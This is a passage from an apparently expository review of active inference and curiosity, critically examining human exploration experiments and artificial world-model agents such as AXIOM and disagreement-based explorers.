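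Matthews and colleagues describe a model by Aenne Brielmann and Peter Dayan that comes closer to such a test. It predicts how much people will like an image from how well the image fits their current predictions and how much it improves their longer-term model. The model accounted for differences between people and for changes in their ratings over time. But the first factor adds value to images that are already easy to predict, so improvement is only part of the model's explanation of pleasure.

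### Does the principle require slope-chasing?

Free energy and expected free energy measure how good or bad a state or policy is, not how fast things are improving. In the rollercoaster example, the rider's errors total 10 over the four moments, while someone who stayed on a bench with an error of 1 at each moment would total only 4. Both finish with an error of 1, so if the rider has learned nothing useful, an agent that minimises total error should stay on the bench.

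Deterding and colleagues write that agents who care only about "prediction error reduction" will search for errors and sometimes create them. This is true of an agent that wants to keep reducing error, but not of one that only wants to have little of it. Kiverstein and colleagues note that, on the standard view, expected states should be pleasant and surprising ones unpleasant. Error dynamics instead makes pleasure depend on how quickly error falls.

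The free-energy principle and error dynamics are still compatible, because evolution could have made progress feel good in animals that need to keep their long-run errors low. Clark similarly argues that curiosity-driven learning is the form that minimising long-term error takes in brains and cultures like ours. But a taste for progress would be just as useful to an animal that maximises reward, so the principle does not require error dynamics.

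Error dynamics explains the dying patient's trip better than long-run error reduction does. If her pleasure depends on how fast she is making sense of new things now, she can enjoy the trip even if she never uses what she learns to make better predictions.

### Culture and the favourite song

Clark doubts that any purely informational goal can explain human flourishing. He imagines an agent in a dark room with a computer that supplies endless simple puzzles. If the agent seeks a steady fall in prediction error, it would be content there, but few people would call that a good life. Rewarding the agent only for faster progress than it expects helps a little, because steady progress would stop being rewarding. But puzzles that produced ever faster progress could still hold its attention, and idle games come close to this.

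Clark argues that people mostly avoid such traps because culture keeps giving them new things to predict. A pianist learns to predict complex melodies with fewer errors, but the musical tradition she works in keeps changing. He concedes that "our peculiar social and intellectual histories" provide most of the explanation for the modern mind. On this view, minimising prediction error helps explain how people learn music, but explains much less about why there is music for them to learn.

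His concession concerns personal growth and the search for novelty. The much-repeated song is a separate problem, because a culture that supplies new songs doesn't explain why someone plays an old one for the hundredth time. Matthews and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the listener may keep finding new details, such as tiny variations in timing, as her attention shifts. The evidence is mixed. In one study, people came to like complex melodies more with repetition, but other studies found that liking fell or didn't depend on complexity. The second is that the pleasure of learning the song may have become attached to the song itself and outlasted the learning. That is plausible, but the song is then an ordinary learned reward, and falling prediction error no longer explains why she still enjoys it.

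In *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind*, a 2015 post on The Brains Blog, Clark suggests that evolution and learning may install a rule that makes a state less valuable the longer an agent stays in it. This would help explain boredom, but it makes the favourite song more puzzling. Clark also asks whether desires for play, novelty and pleasure are really predictions or whether the theory needs a separate account of value, and concludes that "the jury is again out".

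## Do people explore as the theory predicts?

If people score their options by expected free energy (G), they should give up some reward for information and lose interest in a process once they know how it works. Researchers mostly test such predictions by fitting models. They take several formulas for how a person might score the options, adjust each formula's free parameters to that person's choices, and compare how well the formulas fit.

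### Paying the ranger

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, asked 25 people to collect apples in an imaginary forest for 120 trials. On each trial, a participant chose between two paths. The safe path always yielded 6 apples. The risky path yielded 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12, with odds that depended on the context, which changed at random from trial to trial. The risky path averaged 9.6 apples in the good context and 2.4 in the bad one. On some trials, the participant could first give a ranger one apple to find out the context. Participants were paid more at the end if they had more apples.

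Participants usually asked the ranger when they could. In the good context they almost always took the risky path. In the bad context they tried it at first, then mostly took the safe path, but they occasionally went back to the risky path even late in the experiment. The active-inference model didn't reproduce these late returns, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may be due to forgetting.

When participants didn't know the context, both paths averaged 6 apples and people chose them about equally often. The paper's results section therefore reports no aversion to variable rewards, although its discussion says that people leaned towards the safe path. Standard G predicts a preference for the risky path, at least for someone who values every apple equally. Even when a person knows the odds, the number of apples on the risky path gives information about that trial's context (0.317 nats on average),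 and G counts this information although the context is about to change. The information may have attracted participants as much as the variability put them off, but their indifference isn't enough to establish that.

The researchers compared three models using the Bayesian information criterion, which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each free parameter. Active inference did best even though it had the most free parameters, with five. The model-free reinforcement learner had two and tracked the average reward of each option. The model-based reinforcement learner had three and also learned how the contexts produce rewards.

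According to the appendix to *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, both rival models choose by expected reward alone, so neither has a reason to explore. Both start with an expected reward of 6 apples for either path in either context. By these estimates, asking the ranger wastes an apple. In simulations, an active-inference agent with its information terms switched off behaved similarly, rarely asking at first and learning only slowly that asking led to more apples. The human participants, however, had read in their instructions that the two contexts had different rewards, so they had good reason to expect the ranger's information to be useful.

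The ranger's information was also useful. Assuming the contexts are equally common, someone who knows the odds and always asks can take the risky path in the good context and the safe path in the bad one, averaging 7.8 apples, or 6.8 after giving one to the ranger. Without asking, the average is 6, so a reward-seeker who plans ahead would ask too. Charging 2 apples would have made a better test, because the information is worth only 1.8 apples and a pure reward-seeker who knew the odds would not ask.

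The winning model was also more flexible than G. It had separate fitted weights for information about the context, information about the odds, and reward, whereas G gives both kinds of information the same weight. The model's good fit shows that people's choices resemble some weighted sum of these terms. Testing G itself would require checking whether the fit gets worse when the two information weights are constrained to be equal.

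An earlier version of the paper, *The Neural Correlates of Ambiguity and Risk In Human Decision-Making*, compared active inference only with the model-free learner. One reviewer doubted that outperforming that learner was "strong evidence for active inference per se". The researchers then added the model-based learner and used simulated choices to check that their method could tell the three models apart. It could, but this check can't rule out a better model that wasn't included in the comparison.

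### Expected free energy in the brain

The researchers also recorded the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on participants' scalps (electroencephalography, or EEG). They estimated where in the brain the signals came from and looked for regions where activity rose and fell with the quantities in the fitted model.

While participants decided whether to ask, G correlated with activity in the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain. The value of information about the context correlated with activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes. While participants chose a path, both G and the value of information about the odds correlated with activity in the rostral middle frontal gyrus, towards the front of the brain's outer surface. These correlations remained significant after correction for the large number of tests.

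Zhang and colleagues say that brain activity correlated more strongly with G than with reward alone, and infer that G better represents the value that guides action. But in their figures for the first choice, the average t-value (a measure of how reliable a correlation is) in the regions they highlight was about 3.2 for G and 3.7 for reward, though the correlation with G lasted longer. G and reward are also hard to separate in principle, because reward is one of the terms in G.

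The reviewers of the first version pointed out that nobody had fitted a rival model to the EEG data. Some of the comparisons also have simpler explanations. For example, activity differed between the first half of the experiment and the second, when participants knew more about the odds, but they may also have been less alert by then. Replying to later reviews, Zhang and colleagues conceded that the EEG results were "somewhat unstable", because the significant regions changed after the statistical correction. The recordings suggest where to look for signals related to information and reward, but they don't show that the brain adds the two together as in G.

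### Reward-seekers with an exploration bonus

Stronger rivals were available. In a bandit task, a person repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards, like a gambler facing several slot machines. *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters* describes a model that Samuel Gershman applied in 2018 to 44 people choosing between two such options. The model estimates each option's average reward, Q, and its own uncertainty about that average, σ. The probability of choosing the left option is

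P(left) = Φ( β (Q_L − Q_R) / √(σ_L² + σ_R²) + γ (σ_L − σ_R) )

where Φ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first term makes choices more random when the person is more uncertain overall. The second is a bonus for the option she knows less about. Suppose the left option seems to be worth 5 and the right 6, with uncertainties of 4 and 1, and β is 1. With no bonus (γ = 0), the person chooses left 40% of the time. With γ = 0.2, she chooses it 64% of the time, although she expects a smaller reward.

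*Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* fitted models with four exploration strategies to human choices in a two-armed bandit task. The hybrid strategy, which combines random exploration with an uncertainty bonus, had the best Bayesian information criterion under both learning rules tested. In a different task, reused in *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours*, the best model combined two kinds of random exploration with a bonus for new options. All of these models are ordinary reward-learners that also explore. If Zhang and colleagues had included one in their comparison, active inference might have won by a smaller margin or lost.

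Another argument for active inference is that people would benefit from exploring as it prescribes. *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (Marković, Stojić and colleagues, 2021) tested this with simulated agents, not people. The agents chose among 10 to 80 options, one of which was better than the rest. The paper compared active inference with Bayesian upper confidence bound, which favours options that could plausibly be very good, and optimistic Thompson sampling, which picks whichever option looks best in a random draw from the agent's beliefs.

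When the best option changed from time to time but always beat the others by the same margin, active inference did better than both in every condition. When the best option never changed, active inference started well, and with 10 options it led for about 10,000 choices, but it fell behind in the long run. Some agents had become confident in the wrong option and stayed with it. The researchers had to set the strength of the agents' preferences by inspecting the results. They used 0.1 for the stable task and 0.5 for the changing one, and no single value was best for both tasks.

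Marković and colleagues argue that active inference's success in changing environments makes it more credible as an account of human behaviour, since everyday life changes too. But a method can work well without people using it. Active inference's failure in the stable task gives a more specific prediction. If people explore this way, some should settle on an inferior option early in a long, stable task and never find the best one.

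### Choosing what to learn

Bandit tasks offer rewards, so they reveal little about what people would choose to learn for its own sake. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) analysed data from 382 people who played an online game for a flat fee of one dollar. The game had four families of monsters, and players guessed which of two foods each monster liked. In three families, the monsters' appearance determined the answer by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the answer was random. After 15 compulsory trials with each family, players chose freely among the families for 250 more trials.

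The researchers told 196 of the players to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 had no goal. The table shows how the two groups divided their free trials.

| Family | Told to learn | No goal |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, which decides the food | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Two features, one irrelevant | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features that decide the food together | 23.2% | 22.2% |
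| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

Players who were trying to learn spent the most time on the family they could learn nothing about. A simple learning-progress account predicts that they would give up on it. An agent that seeks information gain might persist as long as it considers some untested rule plausible, and an instruction to learn about all four families suggests that each has a rule.

Ten and colleagues modelled each player's choices. A family's attractiveness was a weighted sum of the player's recent success rate with it and her learning progress, measured as the change in success rate over the last 15 trials. They compared models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures fit with a penalty for free parameters, so lower is better. The model with both terms averaged 492, against 693 for random choice, and it was the best model for 71% of the players who were told to learn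 and 74% of the others. On average it beat each player's next-best model by about 22 points. An AIC of 492 means the model typically gave a player's actual choice a probability of about 0.38, compared with 0.25 for random guessing, so it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

The result is also weaker evidence that people seek progress than the paper's title suggests. The average weight on learning progress was close to zero in both groups (0.08 and 0.06, with a standard deviation of about 0.64), so many players must have had negative weights, meaning they tended to avoid families they were improving at. Learning progress improved the fit partly because the model could give each player a different weight, positive or negative.

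Players who did follow progress learned more. Of those whose choices depended mainly on a positive weight for progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those drawn mainly to families where they made many mistakes. From about trial 80, the players drawn to mistakes increasingly chose the random family over the hardest learnable one, much like artificial agents rewarded for prediction error.

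### When to leave

*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) analysed the choices of 55 people in a hide-and-seek game. Three cartoon characters hid behind a long hedge, and the player guessed where each would reappear. One character's hiding places varied a lot around a fairly stable position. Another hid close to a position that often changed, and the third was in between. Players received no reward for a correct guess and could switch characters at any time.

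The researchers calculated learning progress as the drop in a player's prediction error from one trial to the next. A one-standard-deviation rise in learning progress lowered the odds of switching by about 12% (odds ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 0.96). When players did switch, they preferred the character they had played with less (odds ratio 2.39) and the one with more expected learning progress (odds ratio 1.27). The effect of unfamiliarity faded as the game went on.

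This study measures novelty by how few trials a player has spent with a character, whereas active inference uses expected information gain. The two usually decline together, but an agent can have little to learn about a new object that resembles old ones, and a lot to learn about a familiar object that has just changed.

Poli and colleagues call the result direct evidence that people explore to maximise learning progress. However, their analysis didn't include the size of the latest error. An error smaller than the one before counts as progress, even if the player was just lucky, so people who stay after a good guess would produce much the same pattern. The measure of expected progress has a similar weakness. It is the error a player has just made minus the error she expects next. If her errors with a character average 10 and the latest is 25, her expected progress is large, even if the character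 hides at random and her next error will be smaller only because such a bad guess is unusual.

The study also omits choices involving untried activities, which would best separate the two theories. The researchers couldn't calculate expected progress for a character the player had never tried, so they excluded the first switch to each character from this part of the analysis. Ten and colleagues likewise started every player with compulsory trials on all four families, so no player could choose an untried family.

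An earlier experiment, by Adrien Baranes and others in 2014, found no effect of progress. Adults chose among 64 games of varying difficulty and reported how much they were improving, but their reports didn't predict which game they chose next. People tended to move from easier games to harder ones and preferred new games to familiar ones. Poli and colleagues suggest that people may be poor at reporting their own progress, which is one reason to calculate it from their guesses instead.

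Infants can't tell researchers what interests them, so researchers measure how long they look. In a 2020 study by Francesco Poli and others, infants watched partly predictable sequences of events. They tended to keep looking while information gain was high and to look away when there was little left to learn. The same group now cites this finding as evidence about learning progress. The finding fits both the information-gain and learning-progress theories, because an infant who learns from a sequence gains information and improves her predictions.

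Differences between people also complicate the answer. For *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Koolen and colleagues (2024) had 70 current or recent university students play a longer version of the hide-and-seek game. They used questionnaires to measure autistic traits, especially insistence on sameness, but didn't ask about diagnoses. They relied mainly on parents' reports, which they had for 42 of the students.

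Students with low scores for insistence on sameness tended at first to leave an animal when they were making little progress, and later when they expected to make large errors. Students with high scores at first persisted whatever their progress, and only later began to leave when it was low. They also improved more at the learnable patterns. These results are tentative, because the effect on performance was not significant when the researchers used the students' own reports, and the analysis excluded everything students did after the point at which they said they became bored. Still, if the same person can follow learning progress early in a task and avoid errors later, a formula with fixed weights will describe that person's behavior only on average.

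### Fifty unpredictable pictures

All of these tasks let people directly sample what interests them. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) had 57 people navigate a network of 61 images. Clicking one of three discs below an image led to another image. A route of six images led to a goal worth money, two images were traps that sent people back towards the start, and a side branch contained 50 images that appeared in random order. This branch worked like a noisy TV, except that participants clicked to change the image.

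Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, so someone who first found the 2-franc goal had a good reason to keep searching, while someone who found the 4-franc goal had none. But the researchers had made two of the three goals practically impossible to reach.

The 2-franc group searched the most. They kept returning to the random branch and showed no sign of losing interest in later rounds. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept exploring it. Poor memory doesn't seem to explain why people kept going back, because 30 of the 57 participants could draw the whole route from the traps to the last image before the goal afterwards.

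Modirshanechi and colleagues compared four versions of a reinforcement learner that differed only in their intrinsic reward. One was rewarded for reaching images it had rarely seen, another for surprising transitions, and a third for gaining information about how the images were connected. The fourth had no intrinsic reward. They fitted each version to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The version rewarded for reaching rarely seen images performed clearly best, and the one rewarded for gaining information came second. The best version predicted just over 40% of individual choices in the first round and over 60% in the last, compared with 33% for guessing.

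This is evidence against the idea that people mainly seek information about how the world works. An agent with that aim would have left the branch once it learned that the branch was random. It is weaker evidence against G, which the researchers didn't test. If the modeller treats the next image as a hidden state, the branch is like the repeatedly thrown die. Each jump into it resolves ln 50, or 3.91 nats, of uncertainty, so G predicts lasting interest. The researchers describe their model, which has roughly 30 parameters, as a summary of the data and don't claim that it reflects the true mental process.

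Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, compared adults, children and artificial agents in Crafter, an open-ended survival game. They measured how people's progress in exploring the game related to the variety of states they visited (entropy), to information gain and to empowerment. Only entropy and empowerment were consistently positively correlated with progress. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept increasing. These correlations don't show what the players were trying to achieve, but they don't support information gain as the main drive.

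Different tasks may bring out different drives. *A rational analysis of curiosity* (2017) argues that a rational agent should be curious about what it is likely to need later. If the things it encounters often are also the things it will need, it should prefer things it already partly knows, as learning-progress theories predict. If the frequency of encounters doesn't predict future need, it should prefer whatever is newest. On this view, the same goal of having useful knowledge could lead people to prefer unfamiliar images in one experiment and learning progress in another.

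### Information that people can't use

According to Ten and colleagues, most recent research on curiosity offers people information that they can't act on, such as the answer to a trivia question or early notice of whether they will receive a reward. People and other animals ask for the information anyway, and activity in the brain's reward systems reflects this preference. In Tommy Blanchard's experiment, monkeys even gave up some water to learn the result of a gamble sooner.

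An agent that wants only the water has no reason to choose early notice. Neither does an agent that wants to get better at predicting gambles, because early notice teaches it nothing more about the odds. G explains the choice easily, as it does with the sealed envelope. This finding favours an information term over both reward-seeking and learning progress more clearly than any other finding on human and animal exploration.

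But G alone doesn't explain why the monkeys were keener to know in advance when more water was at stake. Another explanation is that animals want good news early because they enjoy looking forward to a reward. They should enjoy this more when the reward is larger. Losses could distinguish the two explanations. An animal that only wants information should be as keen to learn early about a possible loss as about an equally likely gain, while one that wants to enjoy the anticipation should prefer not to know about the loss.

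This alternative applies less well to trivia questions, because their answers are neither good nor bad news. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* describes findings that people are more curious when they expect to learn something or feel on the verge of an answer. It also reports that expected effort doesn't change how curious they are. This fits a model in which effort counts against a choice without reducing the value of the information, but many theories besides active inference also separate the two.

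### What a better fit can show

No one seems to have fitted both G and learning progress to the same choices yet. Zhang and colleagues left out learning progress, Ten's group and Poli's group left out G, and Modirshanechi and colleagues tested neither. Researchers could adapt the monster game to compare the two by dropping the compulsory trials and adding a family whose rule becomes clear only after long practice, because the two accounts differ in their predictions about untried activities and about learners who have stopped improving.

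Even if G clearly predicted choices better than its rivals in such an experiment, that would be evidence about what people value, not evidence that their brains minimise free energy. A reinforcement learner whose reward is the pragmatic value of an outcome plus the information gained would score every option exactly as G does. If it also used the same rule to turn scores into choices, it would make the same choices, so choice data alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

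Zhang and colleagues also mention the complete class theorem and regard the flexibility it implies as a strength, because it lets researchers describe people by their prior beliefs. But that flexibility also makes a good fit weaker evidence for the theory. If all 25 participants had refused to pay the ranger, a modeller could have given them a prior belief that rangers are unreliable, and active inference would have fitted their refusals too.

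## Have artificial agents learned world models this way?

To learn a world model, an agent has to fit the model to the data it has and decide which data to collect next. Minimising prediction error fits the model but, as the dark-room problem illustrates, gives the agent no reason to look for new data. To choose data well, the agent needs an additional objective, such as the information gain in expected free energy (G).

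Engineers were training generative models by lowering variational free energy a decade before Friston stated the free-energy principle, so an artificial agent that fits its model this way is not evidence for the free-energy account of curiosity. A better test is to remove information gain from an agent's objective and see whether the agent learns less. Several research groups have done this, with mixed results.

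### Counting, adding and merging

Most active-inference agents learn parameters by counting outcomes, as in the slot-machine example. In Friston and colleagues' 2025 paper on artificial reasoning, an agent that is unsure of the hidden state splits each count among the possible states according to its beliefs. For example, the animal that hears a rustle and puts the chance of a predator at 0.43 adds 0.43 to its count of rustles made by predators and 0.57 to its count of those made by the wind.

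Counting doesn't help if the model lacks a part it needs. An agent that knows only about falling and sliding has nowhere to record a bounce. Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, describe an agent that can add such parts. Its model sorts observations into clusters, and for each new observation it checks how well the existing clusters predict it. If the log probability density under the best cluster is below a threshold, the agent creates a new cluster. The threshold is

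ln(density under an empty cluster) + ln α

where a larger α makes the agent readier to add clusters. Suppose the observation has a log density of −5 under an empty cluster and α is 0.1, which gives a threshold of −7.3. If a bouncing ball has a log density of −9 under the "falling" cluster, and the other clusters do no better, the agent adds a new one.

A model that only grows will eventually have a separate cluster for almost every event. To simplify it, the agent uses Bayesian model reduction, the test for simpler models from the coloured-ball task. Suppose a slot machine pays out five times in a row. With starting counts of one win and one loss, the probability of this run is 1/6. In a simpler model, the machine practically always pays out, so the starting count for losses is 1/32. This raises the probability of the run to 0.93, and the evidence favours the simpler model by 1.72 nats. If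 the sixth play is a loss, the evidence favours the original model by 1.60 nats.

AXIOM tries merging pairs of clusters every 500 frames. Suppose two clusters each record one occasion when the ball hit the bottom of the screen and the player lost a point. The merged cluster also covers the space between them, so the agent predicts that the player will lose a point wherever the ball lands in that space. AXIOM keeps the merged cluster only if merging doesn't increase the free energy of its predictions about rewards and motion.

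All of these steps improve the model using observations the agent already has. None of them tells the agent where to look next.

### AXIOM

AXIOM plays simple video games from the pixels on the screen, without neural networks. It groups pixels into objects by colour and position, and sorts the objects into types by colour and shape. It describes the objects' movement with a shared set of simple linear patterns, such as falling or bouncing. It uses each object's position, velocity and type, the nearest other object, and the player's action to predict which pattern comes next and whether the player will gain or lose a point.

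Before each move, AXIOM tries out 512 sequences of 32 actions in its world model, simulating each sequence three times. It scores every step by

predicted reward + 0.1 × information gain

and gives later steps slightly less weight. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence. The information gain here is about the parameters of the world model. Heins and colleagues describe this as minimising expected free energy, but an ordinary reward-seeking planner with an exploration bonus could use the same score. The researchers also chose the weight of 0.1 themselves.

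AXIOM's developers also designed the benchmark, which consists of ten games, several of them based on classics such as Pong and Breakout. An agent gets 10,000 steps to learn each game, gaining 1 point for success and losing 1 for failure. The games contain single-coloured shapes that follow continuous paths and interact only occasionally, which closely matches the assumptions about the world built into AXIOM.

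Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with two strong reinforcement learners. DreamerV3 learns a world model with neural networks, while BBF learns to play without one. The researchers also tested AXIOM without information gain and without merging. The table gives the total reward for each game, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM, no information gain | AXIOM, no merging | DreamerV3 | BBF |
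|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −87 | −114 | −90 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | 8 | 14 | −1 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −34 | −27 | −48 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −67 | −45 | −37 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 165 | 35 | 101 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 141 | 60 | 86 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | 45 | −21 | −26 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 48 | 6 | 4 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 197 | 168 | 122 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −45 | −55 | −96 |
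| Sum | 712 | 849 | 371 | 21 | 15 |

The full version of AXIOM beat both BBF and DreamerV3 in six games and tied with the better of them in two. It did worse than both in Cross and Drive, although Heins and colleagues write that it was at least on par in every game. Its biggest leads were in Gold and Hunt, where the other two had learned almost nothing after 10,000 steps. With ten times as many steps, BBF reached AXIOM's level in Hunt, but DreamerV3 made no measurable progress. In Gold, both improved but stayed below AXIOM.

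### Did curiosity help AXIOM?

Removing the information gain raised AXIOM's score in eight of the ten games. The version without it beat both rivals in nine games, while the full version did so in six.

Curiosity clearly helped only in Bounce, a version of Pong, where the score was 27 with information gain and 8 without it. The curious version also did slightly better in Impact, but the difference was much smaller than the variation between runs. Curiosity lowered the score most in Cross, by 61 points. It lowered scores by between 17 and 19 points in Aviate, Drive, Fruits and Gold, and the loss in Drive is the clearest of these because scores there varied little between runs. The incurious version scored higher in Explode, Hunt and Jump, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

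Heins and colleagues explain that collisions and other failures are very informative at first, so a curious agent repeats them. In the game Explode, information gain influenced the agent's behaviour for only the first few hundred steps, and expected reward guided it after that.

The incurious agent's score on Cross overstates how well it did. In this game the player has to cross a busy road. Without information gain, the agent stopped trying after its first few collisions. It scored −7 because it lost few points after that, but it had also stopped learning how to cross. The total reward counts the points lost while exploring but not any benefit after step 10,000, so a longer test might favour the curious agent.

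Merging also made curiosity less useful in Cross. The agent merged its safe moves up the road into one familiar cluster, so hitting a car looked more informative than continuing to the other side. Without merging, each position on the road had its own cluster, so the agent sought out unfamiliar positions near the top, and its score rose from −68 to −34.

Heins and colleagues expect information gain to matter more in games where exploration is difficult. That is plausible, but they designed the benchmark's games so that success wouldn't depend on it, which makes the benchmark a poor test of curiosity in general. It does show that AXIOM's fast learning in these games didn't come from its information-gain term.

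Merging contributed much more. Without it, the score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt, where the player moves freely in two dimensions and has to generalise from one place to another. Extra built-in knowledge also helped. In another version, the researchers fixed the distance at which objects interact, so the agent didn't have to learn it. This version scored higher than the standard one in nine games, with a total score of 935, but the researchers had to tune the distance for different games.

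The study didn't test AXIOM without its assumptions about objects, so it can't measure their contribution directly. The assumptions probably account for much of AXIOM's success, because they fit the games so well and neither rival has them. Heins and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they engineered these assumptions and that the agent didn't discover them.

These assumptions also make the model easy to inspect and correct. When the researchers changed all the colours halfway through a game, AXIOM at first treated familiar objects as new types, and its score often fell before recovering. They prevented this in some games by making the model identify objects by shape instead of colour. That didn't work in games such as Fruits, where the fruits and the dangerous rocks have the same shape.

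### Choosing between rival rules

Curiosity helped much more in the 2025 version of the coloured-ball task, in which Friston and colleagues let the agent seek information about the rules themselves. The agent needs a list of candidate rules to do this.

The difficulty is the number of possible rules. The 27 arrangements of the balls, four places to look and four responses make 432 combinations, each of which could be correct or not, so there are 2⁴³² possible rules. Friston and colleagues narrowed this down by assuming that the colour of one particular ball determines which ball shows the answer. Any of the three balls could play this role, and there are 27 ways to assign its three colours to the three positions. This gives 81 rules, of which 79 are different.

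The table compares agents that sought different kinds of information over 64 simulated games. The score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones.

| Information the agent sought | Finding the rule | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, parameters and rules | 19.4 trials on average | 150 |
| Hidden states only | 28.5 trials on average | 89 |
| None | About half of the games failed within 64 trials | 51 |

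In one of its 64 games, the fully curious agent settled on the wrong rule after only six trials, despite the demanding threshold of 16 nats.

It is less clear how much the new term, information about rules, adds. Only one example shows the effect of removing that term alone. In that example, the fully curious agent found the rule on trial 18, while an agent that sought information only about states and parameters still couldn't decide between two rules after 32 trials. The averages in the table come from removing the rule and parameter terms together.

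The task also avoids the conflict that hurt AXIOM, because the researchers switched off the agent's preference for correct answers until it found the rule. An agent with no preferences and no information gain behaves at random. The comparison therefore shows that choosing observations to gain information is better than choosing them randomly, but it doesn't include an agent that explores to get more correct answers later.

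Even the fully curious agent learned much more slowly than it could have. Seven rounds of "correct" or "incorrect" feedback are enough to identify one of 79 rules if each round eliminates about half of those remaining. The agent took more than 19 trials, and it answered on nearly every one of the five moves in a trial. Some of this slowness is unavoidable, because the agent also has to learn the colours of the balls and become very confident before it commits to a rule.

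### A robot that learns to follow commands

Tinker and colleagues studied curiosity in simulated robots that had to learn both movements and the words for them. Each robot resembles a small crane truck, with two driven wheels, a jointed arm, touch sensors and a camera that produces images of only 16 × 16 pixels. It hears commands made up of a verb, a colour and an object, such as "push red cube". Six verbs, six colours and five objects give 180 possible commands. They trained the robots on 60 of these and tested them on the other 120.

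In each attempt, the robot had up to 30 steps to carry out a command and received a reward if it succeeded. Whenever the robot achieved any goal in the vocabulary, even the wrong one, a simulated tutor named what it had done.

All the robots learned their world models by minimising variational free energy. The researchers varied only the curiosity reward between groups of ten robots. One group had no curiosity reward, another had one for sight, touch and arm position, and the last had one that also covered the tutor's voice.

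After 60,000 rounds of training, the fully curious robots succeeded at 85.1% of the untrained commands, compared with 41% for the incurious ones. Robots with partial curiosity came in between. Training the incurious robots for twice as long raised their success rate to 80.8%. Curiosity therefore made learning faster, but the robots could learn nearly as much without it if they had more training.

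This is better evidence for curiosity than the AXIOM results, because the fitting method stayed the same and only the choice of actions differed. But the tutor speaks only when the robot achieves something that has a name, so curiosity about the tutor's voice may work much like a reward for reaching any goal in the vocabulary. The gain from curiosity about the other senses is easier to attribute to exploration.

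Success on untrained commands fell to 29% when there were only 48 possible commands, with a third of them again used in training. Having more words to combine seems to have forced the robots to learn what each word contributed. Early in training, they could carry out only the exact commands they had practised, and they learned to recombine the words later.

Tinker and colleagues also tested a standard reinforcement learner with memory, which did much worse. But it lacked the world model that the other robots had, so its poor result doesn't show how much curiosity helped. None of the comparisons included a rival form of curiosity, such as learning progress.

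Researchers disagree about whether curiosity can be a learned habit. Friston and colleagues argue that an agent can learn to infer hidden states quickly but "cannot learn to be curious", because the value of an observation depends on what the agent already knows. Tinker and colleagues trained their robots to choose actions that had previously led to large changes in belief, and describe this as learning to be curious.

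A fixed rule linking what an agent sees to what it does will go out of date as the agent learns. But the robot's actions also depend on its memory of what it has just observed, and it keeps adjusting its habits as its world model improves. It can therefore learn to explore without calculating the expected information gain of every plan, though its habits may lag behind its knowledge.

### Exploring by disagreement

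Reinforcement-learning researchers have built curious agents with world models without using the free-energy principle. *Plan2Explore*, from 2020, is an influential example. *Learning to See through Action* describes how it trains its exploring behaviour inside the world model and uses several small networks that each predict what will happen one step ahead. The agent seeks out situations where their predictions differ.

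Disagreement between networks separates ignorance from noise for much the same reason as information gain does. Suppose three networks give the probability that a door will open as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. At least two of them must be wrong, so trying the door should teach the agent something. For a fair coin, all three should eventually give heads a probability of 0.5, so they stop disagreeing even though each flip remains unpredictable.

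The connection with G can be exact. If the agent considers the three networks equally likely to be right, its overall forecast for the door is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. The networks' individual forecasts have an average entropy of 0.448 nats. The difference, 0.245 nats, is the expected information gain about which network is right. For the coin, the same calculation gives zero. Many systems instead use the variance of the predictions, which is easier to compute but usually gives different values.

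According to *SENSEI* (2025), the original networks predicted a compressed version of the next image, while newer versions predict the hidden state in the agent's world model. *InDRiVE* (2025) applies this method to self-driving cars, using the networks' disagreement about DreamerV3's hidden states to guide exploration before the car has any task.

Other recent agents don't use a group of networks. The agent in *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025) looks for situations where a video-predicting world model is uncertain about what comes next. This may make it more vulnerable to noise, since a model should remain uncertain about random events however much it learns. The agent in *Second Thoughts* (Tran and Yu, 2026) imagines several courses of action and uses the spread in their expected rewards as a signal to explore. It matched or beat the strongest rival on 15 of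 18 control tasks, but that result also reflects a new way of deciding when to follow a plan.

*EpicWorldModel* (2026) includes a test like the one for AXIOM. Removing the exploration term from its planner lowered the success rate in a large visual maze by 7 percentage points with one kind of predictor and by 6 with another. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But the drop fits the results of the 2026 maze experiments with epistemic priors, in which information-seeking helped most when an agent had to go out of its way to get information.

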